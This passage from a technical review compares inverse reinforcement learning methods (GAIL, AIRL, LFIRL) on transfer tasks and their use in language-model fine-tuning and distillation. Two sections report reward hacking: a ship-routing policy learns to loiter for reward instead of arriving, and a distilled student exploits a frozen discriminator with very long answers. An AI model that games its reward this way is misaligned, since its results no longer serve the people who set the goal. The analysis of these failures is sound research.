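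GAIL's 61.7% is harder to reconcile with the theory, in which a perfect discriminator ends up outputting ½ everywhere and so cannot train a new policy. The discrepancy probably arises because the learners in this study never matched the experts. The policy trained alongside PEMIRL's reward reached only 4.2% of its destinations, whereas a new policy trained on the same reward after it was frozen reached 59.2%. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues don't report the equivalent figure for GAIL's own policy, but if that policy was also far from the experts, the discriminator could still distinguish between them. A discriminator that has learned to associate approaching the destination with real ships can guide a new policy on voyages outside the training data.

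For PEMIRL, then, a new policy trained on the frozen reward did far better than the policy trained alongside it, the opposite of what Ni and colleagues would predict. But GAIL's results varied widely between runs, which fits their underlying concern that what a discriminator learns depends on the policy it was last trained against.

Reaching the destination is also a lenient standard, since the new policies took less direct routes than real ships. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues computed routes by planning on the rewards, those from the ordinary logit were 12 to 14 times too long. The linear reward gave the most realistic routes, which followed the right corridor at 0.77 of the correct length, but it was the worst reward for training a new policy.

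A good fit to the demonstrations is also not enough to show that a reward can train a policy. The original PEMIRL code predicted the ships' next moves better than any other method meant to recover a reward, but its frozen reward ranged from nearly useless to fairly good across runs. Behavioural cloning, which provides no reward, predicted the moves slightly better still.

### When a new policy exploits the reward

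The new policy trained on the linear reward improved at first, reaching 38.5% of its destinations. With further training it got worse and settled at 17.5%, because it had learned to loiter in areas of high reward instead of finishing the voyage. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues see this as consistent with reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

Joint training offers some protection against this. If the learner starts to loiter, loitering appears in its data but not in the expert's, so the next update lowers the reward for it. A frozen reward is not corrected in this way. The damage also grows with training, so a user who cannot measure success independently would not know when to stop.

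The constant that AIRL leaves undetermined also matters because it can cause loitering. A voyage ends when the ship arrives, so adding a positive constant to the reward at every step favours longer voyages. Suppose the true reward is −0.1 per step and the ship is 10 steps from its destination. Ignoring discounting, the total reward is −1 for sailing straight there and −51.2 for drifting until the 512-step limit. If the learned reward is 0.2 too high at every step, these totals become 1 and 51.2, so a new policy will drift.

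AIRL's discriminator may not detect this error. With $\gamma=0.99$, adding 0.2 to $g$ and 20 to $h$ in every state leaves $f=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ unchanged, unless the implementation fixes the value of $h$ at the destination. The 80.9% figure suggests that the constant did little harm in this study, but a user should check the constant whenever a policy can end an episode.

Adding a constant to the linear reward at every step of a voyage doesn't change the resulting policy, as long as every course of action collects the constant for the same number of steps. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues prove this in an appendix, but they wrongly say that the proof also covers destinations whose value is fixed at zero. In that case, a ship that loiters keeps collecting the constant, while a ship that has arrived does not.

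### Comparing learned and true rewards directly

In a simulator, one can also compare the learned reward with the true one without training a policy. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for six tasks, including three mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robot hand that turns a pen. It computes the correlation between each method's reward and the true reward on the same state-action pairs.

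AIRL's reward tracked the true reward fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.66. Its average rank correlation, which considers only the order of the rewards, was 0.74. Its lowest correlation was 0.44, on the kitchen task. Two relatives of GAIL that use a diffusion model in the discriminator did about as well as AIRL, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.63.

These figures are hard to interpret because reward shaping can lower the correlation without changing the best policy. In the two-exit example from the discussion of AIRL's theory, a policy trained on the fully trained $f(s,a)$ copies the expert perfectly at the original junction. Yet the correlation between $f(s,a)$ and the true reward is also only 0.44 if we count each state-action pair once. A high correlation doesn't guarantee a good policy either, since training may lead a new policy to the states where the learned reward is wrong.

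LFIRL, the new method in this paper, had the highest average correlation, at 0.77. It learns a reward without alternating between reward and policy updates. LFIRL starts from the identity $\log\pi_E(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Since $V$ does not depend on the action, $\log\pi_E$ and $Q$ have the same gradient with respect to the action. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise, learns this gradient from the demonstrations. LFIRL fits $Q$ so that its gradient matches, computes $V$ from $Q$, and obtains the reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

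This leaves one unknown number per state, as with the cyclist's reward, because adding any $b(s)$ to $Q(s,a)$ doesn't change how it varies with the action. The demonstrations don't determine these numbers. LFIRL chooses them mainly by minimizing the squared rewards on recorded transitions, and by setting the value to zero where episodes end. Leaving out this step made the results worse on the tasks tested. State-only AIRL resolves the same ambiguity by assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the action.

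Chen and colleagues also trained new SAC policies on the frozen rewards for the mazes and the kitchen. They report that LFIRL's rewards gave the best or nearly the best results in most cases. They kept the dynamics the same, so the experiment doesn't test whether LFIRL's way of choosing $b(s)$ produces a reward that transfers to new dynamics.

LFIRL is also much faster than AIRL. On the kitchen task it took 1.9 hours, including training the diffusion policy, while AIRL took 9.6 hours. It avoids the heavy computation that Ho and Ermon complained about because it trains no policy with reinforcement learning. Someone who wants to act on its reward still has to train a policy afterwards.

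### The 2017 transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested their learned rewards under changed dynamics in random 16-state environments. They drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward in the new environment. The state-only reward gave the same performance as the true reward, but the state-action reward was only marginally better than acting at random.

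The second test was a small maze in which an agent has to get past a wall to reach a goal. The way past the wall was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently. State-action AIRL's reward encouraged the new policy to take the old path, which the wall now blocked, and GAIL's copied policy also tried to take that path.

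In the third test, the learner saw demonstrations of a four-legged "ant" running forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so that it needed a completely different gait. The average returns over five runs were:

| Method | Return on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| New policy on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy on state-only AIRL's reward | 130.3 |
| New policy on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
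| New policy on GAN-GCL's state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's original policy | −58.8 |

With the policy trained on state-only AIRL's reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the original expert had run sideways. The ant's return was only 41% of what was possible with the true reward, or about half if measured from GAIL's −58.8 instead of from zero. Fu and colleagues say that state-only AIRL's rewards still produce "optimal or near-optimal behavior" in their transfer tests, which is too generous for the ant.

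State-action AIRL failed here too. Fu and colleagues report that the ant did not move forward at all with any of the alternatives to state-only AIRL. The comparison with GAIL is uneven because GAIL's policy had to control the disabled ant without any practice, while AIRL's new policies trained on it. But state-action AIRL's new policies also trained on the disabled ant and still failed, so practice alone cannot explain the success of state-only AIRL.

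Removing the action from the reward was not enough for transfer either, because the method must also learn the original task well. GAN-GCL, which classifies whole trajectories, had not learned a good reward even for the original ant, and its state-only reward transferred poorly.

Fu and colleagues had ruled out GAIL's discriminator as a reward on theoretical grounds, and they did not train a new policy on it. The shipping study shows that a discriminator trained in practice can be more useful than the theory suggests, at least if the dynamics stay the same. If the dynamics change, a discriminator given both states and actions would probably have the same problem as state-action AIRL. One given only states might do better, but none of the transfer experiments described here tested this.

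Ni and colleagues later used the same disabled ant and reported returns of 145.5 for maximum entropy IRL and 141.1 for f-IRL. Their figures for AIRL and the true reward are identical to those of Fu and colleagues, who trained their policies with a different algorithm, so the small lead over AIRL is weak evidence that either method is better. Their figure for GAIL, −29.9, is the one Fu and colleagues gave for the maze, not the ant.

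Three methods with state-only rewards scored between 130 and 146, less than half the score of a policy trained on the true reward. One possible reason is that a state-only reward can't penalize effort. Another is that a crawling ant gets into positions that a running ant never does, and the demonstrations provide little information about the reward in those positions. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

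### PPO for the reward, SAC for the new policy

A new policy can also fail because the reinforcement learning algorithm is too weak, even if the reward is good. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues learned rewards using AIRL with either PPO or SAC, then trained new policies on each reward with each algorithm. They tested five pairs of environments, with five runs each. Two pairs repeated the 2017 tests with the maze and the disabled ant. Two others used mazes with more complicated walls, and in the last pair the ant's legs doubled in length.

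Rewards learned with PPO transferred well when SAC trained the new policy. In all five pairs, this combination did clearly better than the baselines and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. When PPO trained the new policy instead, the results were good in the simplest maze but weaker elsewhere. Part of the gap on the disabled ant in 2017 may therefore have come from the new policy's training, although the same algorithm did much better there with the true reward.

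The rewards learned with SAC transferred badly, whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SAC's entropy bonus, but their theorem does not establish that the bonus is the cause. The mismatch between SAC's stored data and AIRL's $\log\pi$ term could also explain the poor transfer.

They also tested whether the result depends on when the reward is frozen, using rewards from five random points between 4 and 5 million training steps in the maze and five between 9 and 10 million for the ant. The new policies did well with all of them. This counts against the claim that AIRL's reward suits only the policy being trained at the time, though by then the old policy was probably changing little. GAIL's discriminator seems less dependable in this respect, since Luo and colleagues found that the final discriminator ranked clumsy behaviour above skilled behaviour.

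The algorithm as printed passes the discriminator's logit, $f-\log\pi$, to the new policy, but it is unclear whether $\pi$ is the old policy or the new one. If $\pi$ is the old policy, this reward is close to zero after successful training, as in the last row of the junction table. If $\pi$ is the new policy, the formula amounts to $f$ with an entropy bonus. The good results suggest that $\pi$ is the new policy, or that the experiments used $g$ alone. Someone who reimplements AIRL and saves the wrong output could easily conclude that its reward doesn't transfer.

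### Demonstrations from several environments

All of these transfer tests use demonstrations from a single environment and assume that the reward ignores actions. Demonstrations from several environments can in theory remove the need for this assumption. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) used several environments for a more ambitious goal. They tried to learn a reward for a new combination of dynamics and goal, when the learner has seen each before but never the two together. For example, the learner may have seen a robot run fast on normal ground and slowly on slippery ground, and now has to run fast on slippery ground.

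ConTraIRL trains two networks. One represents what expert states have in common when the dynamics are the same but the goals differ, and the other represents what they have in common when the goal is the same but the dynamics differ. For a new combination of dynamics and goal, the reward of a state is its similarity to the expert's average state under the same dynamics plus its similarity to the expert's average state with the same goal. Both comparisons use only states from the same phase of the task, such as standing, walking or running. The method needs labels for the phase, the dynamics and the goal.

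On four simulated robots, ConTraIRL reached 93 to 97% of the expert's return in the new combinations. TraIRL, an earlier method that learns one shared representation for all the source environments, reached only 50 to 57%. When the goal stayed the same and only the dynamics varied, both methods reached 96 to 98%. AIRL was not part of these comparisons, but its transfer tests also change only the dynamics. A single shared reward can be enough when the task stays the same, but it lacks information needed for a new goal.

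The learner in these experiments also had help from the new environment. It trained there while the reward was still changing, and it saw 20% of the states from one expert trajectory recorded there. On HalfCheetah, the results depended heavily on these states:

| Expert states from the new environment | ConTraIRL | TraIRL | SFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
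| 5% | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

SFM imitates the expert's states without learning an explicit reward, and with 20% of the states it did nearly as well as ConTraIRL. High scores in this experiment therefore come partly from imitating the expert in the new environment. Gui and colleagues say their work does not cover transfer without any expert states from the new environment. State-only AIRL had no demonstrations from the disabled ant's changed body, so its score of 130.3 and ConTraIRL's 0.95 measure different kinds of transfer.

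## Reward learning and direct imitation in language models

In the control experiments, the best reason to learn a reward was that it could still work after the dynamics changed. Text gives little scope for such changes. When a language model answers a prompt, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The next state is the old text with the token appended. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, describe these dynamics as known, deterministic and tree-structured. (They are less predictable if the model uses tools or talks to a user.)

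Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to give high probability to each token of an expert's answers, so it is behavioural cloning. The expert may be a person or a stronger model. The adversarial alternative trains a discriminator to tell the expert's answers from the model's own, then uses the discriminator's output as the model's reward.

### What the demonstrations determine

The tree structure undermines the way state-only AIRL identifies a reward. Each state includes the last token, so a reward that depends only on the state can still express any preference between tokens. Each text also has only one predecessor, so for any $g$ there is an $h$ that makes $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ fit the expert exactly.

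The expert's probabilities do determine the total reward of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. In the maximum causal entropy model without discounting, it is

$$R(x,y)=\log\pi_E(y|x)+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to that prompt. If two answers differ in total reward, the difference could belong to the token where they diverge, to the last token, or to several tokens in between.

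### Why learn a reward from the same demonstrations?

SFT already estimates $\log\pi_E(y|x)$, and a reward learned from the same demonstrations contains no extra information about the expert. Swamy and colleagues prove that in one case learning a reward changes nothing at all. SPIN, a method from 2024, trains a model to prefer the expert's answers to its own samples, with the model's own log-probabilities serving as the reward. In a simplified version with a linear loss, the samples contribute an average gradient of

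$$E_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y|x)=\nabla 1=0,$$

so the expected update is exactly that of SFT.

A separate reward model could still help in several ways. The usual argument is that a learner trained on its own output learns to recover from its mistakes. Swamy and colleagues doubt this applies to language models, which cannot delete a token they have written. But a model that reasons before answering can write that an attempt failed and then try another.

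A small model may also be unable to match a large one. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, so the small model gives probability even to answers it cannot write well. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a teacher whose output distribution has several peaks and a student limited to a single bell curve. SFT spread the student's distribution over all the peaks, while adversarial training concentrated it on those the student could reach.

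Demonstrations often contain an answer without the reasoning behind it. Training a reasoning model on them by maximum likelihood would require summing the probability of the answer over every possible chain of reasoning, which is infeasible. A reward on the answer avoids this sum, because the model can generate its own reasoning and learn to favor whatever leads to good answers.

### Judging can be easier than writing

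Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, that judging an answer can be easier to learn than producing one. In a maze, for example, a judge only needs to recognise paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall, whereas a policy needs the right direction at every position. If training finds a simple judge, RL only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple judges, while SFT searches among all policies and may need more data to find a good one.

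One set of experiments compared two methods of training Pythia models to summarise online posts using preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with the better one marked. Both methods started from the same model and used the same data and optimiser. One trained the policy directly on the pairs. The other first trained a reward model on the pairs, used it to rank 25 new answers per prompt, and trained the policy on the best and worst of these. The method with a reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge.

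Two results suggest that judging summaries is easier than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. Reward models that scored whole summaries also predicted preferences better than models whose reward was a sum of token log-probabilities, although both kinds started from the same network.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to remove the difference in difficulty. When the summaries were only two words long, the reward model improved the win rate by about one point at most. It gave no improvement when quality was measured by ROUGE-L, which roughly counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the reference for each post, and anyone who knows the reference can write it down as the summary.

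These results fit the explanation but do not prove it. The two-word experiment also changed the source of the preferences, since GPT-4o generated and ranked the summaries. If the explanation is right, the reward model's advantage should disappear with enough data, but it stayed about the same at every dataset size Swamy and colleagues tried. They suggest that the full dataset was still too small, and they claim only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives.

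The argument is also weaker for demonstrations than for preferences. Preference labels identify the better answer, but a discriminator's labels identify only which answer came from the expert. Length or style may be the easiest way to distinguish the expert's answers from the model's, so a discriminator that is easy to learn may be a poor measure of quality.

### Imitating GPT-5 without keeping a reward

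Chi and colleagues applied adversarial training to distillation, in which a small student model learns from a large teacher. Their method, GAD (generative adversarial distillation), needs only the teacher's text. The discriminator scores complete answers and learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's for the same prompt. The student trains on this score with GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. As in GAIL, the method produces only a policy.

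The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from real conversations. The students were five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GAD and the SFT baseline each trained for three epochs, and GAD's first epoch was also SFT. GPT-4o judged the responses, and GAD scored higher than SFT for every student on all four test sets, by 0.5 to 2.2 points and by 1.5 on average. On the main test set, the largest student scored 52.1 with GAD and 50.6 with SFT, while the teacher scored 51.7.

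GPT-4o scored GAD's answers higher than SFT's, but SFT's were closer to the teacher's in length and wording. On the main test set, the largest student's answers averaged 439 tokens with GAD and 319 with SFT, while the teacher's averaged 329. The SFT student also shared more short word sequences with the teacher. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, which may have favoured longer answers. But human annotators also chose GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

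GAD's lead over SFT depends on training details. With an ordinary classification loss like GAIL's, the 3-billion-parameter student scored only 0.4 points above SFT on the main test set and 0.2 on the others. When the discriminator had no initial training, the 7-billion-parameter student did slightly worse than SFT. When Chi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher, SFT was ahead in one of eight comparisons and nearly tied in another.

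GAD's reward also depends on the current student. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the ideal score is $\log\tau(y|x)-\log\pi(y|x)$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\tau$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student. Like the logit of an ordinary discriminator, this score is the same for every answer to a prompt once the student matches the teacher.

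To make the reward change more slowly, Ma and colleagues drew half of each discriminator batch from the answers of earlier versions of the student. This raised the scores of students with 7 and 8 billion parameters by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points compared with training on current answers alone. Fu and colleagues mixed in samples from earlier policies for a similar reason. AIRL also adds the learner's log-probability back to the score, which neither of these distillation methods does. Here, that correction would leave only $\log\tau$ and a constant. For whole answers, it would be a sum over hundreds of tokens, which could bring back the high variance that was a problem for GAN-GCL.

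### Learning to reason from answers alone

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that learns from demonstrations containing questions and expert answers but no reasoning. A single language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers. The critic reasons about an expert answer and a policy answer, then picks the expert's or declares a tie. RARO trains both roles with GRPO, rewarding the critic for identifying the expert answer and the policy for fooling the critic, with partial rewards for ties.

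Cai and colleagues tested RARO with Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24; DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems; and poetry writing. The table gives percentage accuracy for the first two tasks and, for poetry, the percentage of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the expert's.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
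|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| RL on the model's own probability of the expert's answer | 2.2 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RL with a program that checks answers | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | – |

RARO beat SFT on every task, but SFT trained the model to answer without reasoning first. On Countdown, SFT's accuracy was the same at every token limit, while RARO's rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens, which was below SFT's, to 61.3% with 4,096. Much of RARO's advantage therefore comes from using more tokens to search for an answer. Adding explanations written by the untrained model to the SFT data was a poor substitute. It raised accuracy on DeepMath to 48.6% for the 7B model but lowered it on Countdown to 12.5%.

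The results offer some support for Swamy and colleagues' argument. RARO closed 81% of the gap between SFT and RL that uses a checking program on Countdown, where checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic. With a model of the same size, it closed only 37% of the gap on DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem. But the 7B model closed 64% of the DeepMath gap, so the strength of the critic also matters.

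RARO's lead over SFT depends partly on several additions. On DeepMath with the 1.5B model, RARO's accuracy fell to 35.4% without stored answers from earlier policies, 35.9% without the critic's reasoning, and 36.9% when the critic judged one answer at a time. SFT reached 35.7%.

### Where fine-tuning does as well

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) aim to learn a reward that remains useful after training. Their method, R-AIRL, takes only its reward formula, the logit, from AIRL. Its discriminator is an ordinary token classifier without AIRL's $\log\pi$ or shaping terms.

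The demonstrations include the expert's reasoning, so SFT trains on that reasoning too. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU-Pro (mainly scientific questions) and MedReason (medical questions). The R-AIRL results are for the version with one score at the end of each answer, which was usually the best of three versions.

| Task | Model | SFT | R-AIRL | RL with correct answers |
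|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

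R-AIRL scores higher than SFT in seven of nine rows, but by a large margin only on GSM8K. Over the six rows for other benchmarks, the two methods' averages differ by less than 0.1 points. On AIME, a much harder mathematics contest, both methods solved only 3 to 4% of the problems with Qwen3-4B, too few to show which is better.

People wrote the GSM8K demonstrations, while language models wrote the others. SFT trains a model to reason in the style of its demonstrations, and the human style may suit these models less well than their own. This could explain part of the large gap on GSM8K.

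R-AIRL, unlike SFT, also uses the demonstrations to label the learner's reasoning for the discriminator. The reasoning is a positive example if the learner's final answer matches the expert's, and a negative one otherwise. This requires no separate checking program, but when the expert is right, the labels match those such a program would give.

Fanconi and colleagues tested how much the choice of labels matters, using Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. When the labels only distinguished expert from learner, as in GAIL, accuracy was 31%. Labelling responses by whether their final answers matched the expert's raised accuracy to 56% and the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Much of R-AIRL's success on GSM8K may therefore come from comparing final answers rather than from adversarial training. The result also supports the worry that a discriminator trained only to distinguish expert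 from learner learns style instead of quality.

### Ranking answers with the learned reward

Fanconi and colleagues tested R-AIRL's reward separately from training by sampling 16 answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random choice from the same 16 in 26 of 27 combinations of task, model and reward version. For the R-AIRL versions in the table above, choosing by reward raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 55.6% to 62.1%. With many samples, taking a majority vote among the answers also worked well, and weighting the votes by reward worked best overall.

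The reward was also useful for other models and subjects. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards learned with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B to rank answers from a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with SFT. The ranking improved accuracy in all 18 combinations of reward model, training subject and test subject, by up to 13 points. For text, applying a reward to new models and subjects is a more relevant test of reuse than changing the dynamics.

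In another experiment, they inserted one arithmetic error into each of a set of correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the token rewards. The drop was within one token of the error in 48 to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. Demonstrations alone do not determine how to divide a reward among tokens, but R-AIRL also trains on expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors. Since these include the same kinds of error as the test, it is unclear how well the method would locate other kinds.

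RARO's critic can also rank answers by comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers per problem, this raised accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 53.6% for the 1.5B model and from 49.1% to 57.9% for the 3B model.

Training on a frozen reward is a harder test than ranking, because RL searches for answers that score highly whether or not they are good. Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator against a fixed SFT student, froze the discriminator, and then trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. GAD, which keeps updating its discriminator, did not have this problem over thousands of steps. The frozen discriminator was trained against only one fixed student, so this experiment does not show whether the final discriminator from a GAD run would fail in the same way.

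### Rewards without a discriminator

One can also learn a reward for text without a discriminator. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted an IRL method called IQLearn, which in their version minimises

$$E_E\Big[\lambda\big(\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma v(s')\big)^2-\log\pi(a|s)\Big].$$

The last term is the SFT loss, so $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary SFT. The expression in the inner brackets is the reward that Cao and colleagues derived for a policy $\pi$ with value function $v$. IQLearn therefore favors policies that a small reward can explain. It needs no separate network for $v$. Adding the same number to all of a language model's logits in a state leaves its token probabilities unchanged, so that number can represent the state's value.

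Wulfmeier and colleagues compared SFT, IQLearn and GAIL on tasks that included summarisation and school mathematics, using T5 and PaLM2 models. The IRL methods matched or outperformed SFT and produced more varied output. The gains with T5 were small, though clearer in mathematics. GAIL had to start from an SFT model and needed an SFT term in its loss to stay stable. IQLearn trained only on the demonstrations, so its gains cannot come from training on the model's own samples.

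Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, extract a reward from an ordinary SFT model. They prove that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, the family that includes IQLearn, and that an SFT model therefore contains an implicit reward for each token. They measure this reward relative to a baseline and use it for further RL. The resulting models did better than the original SFT models on instruction-following tests.

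The log-probabilities of an SFT model are the trivial reward from the background section, so maximising them with an entropy bonus of weight 1 would only reproduce the SFT model. The improvement must therefore come from the baseline or from a different training objective.
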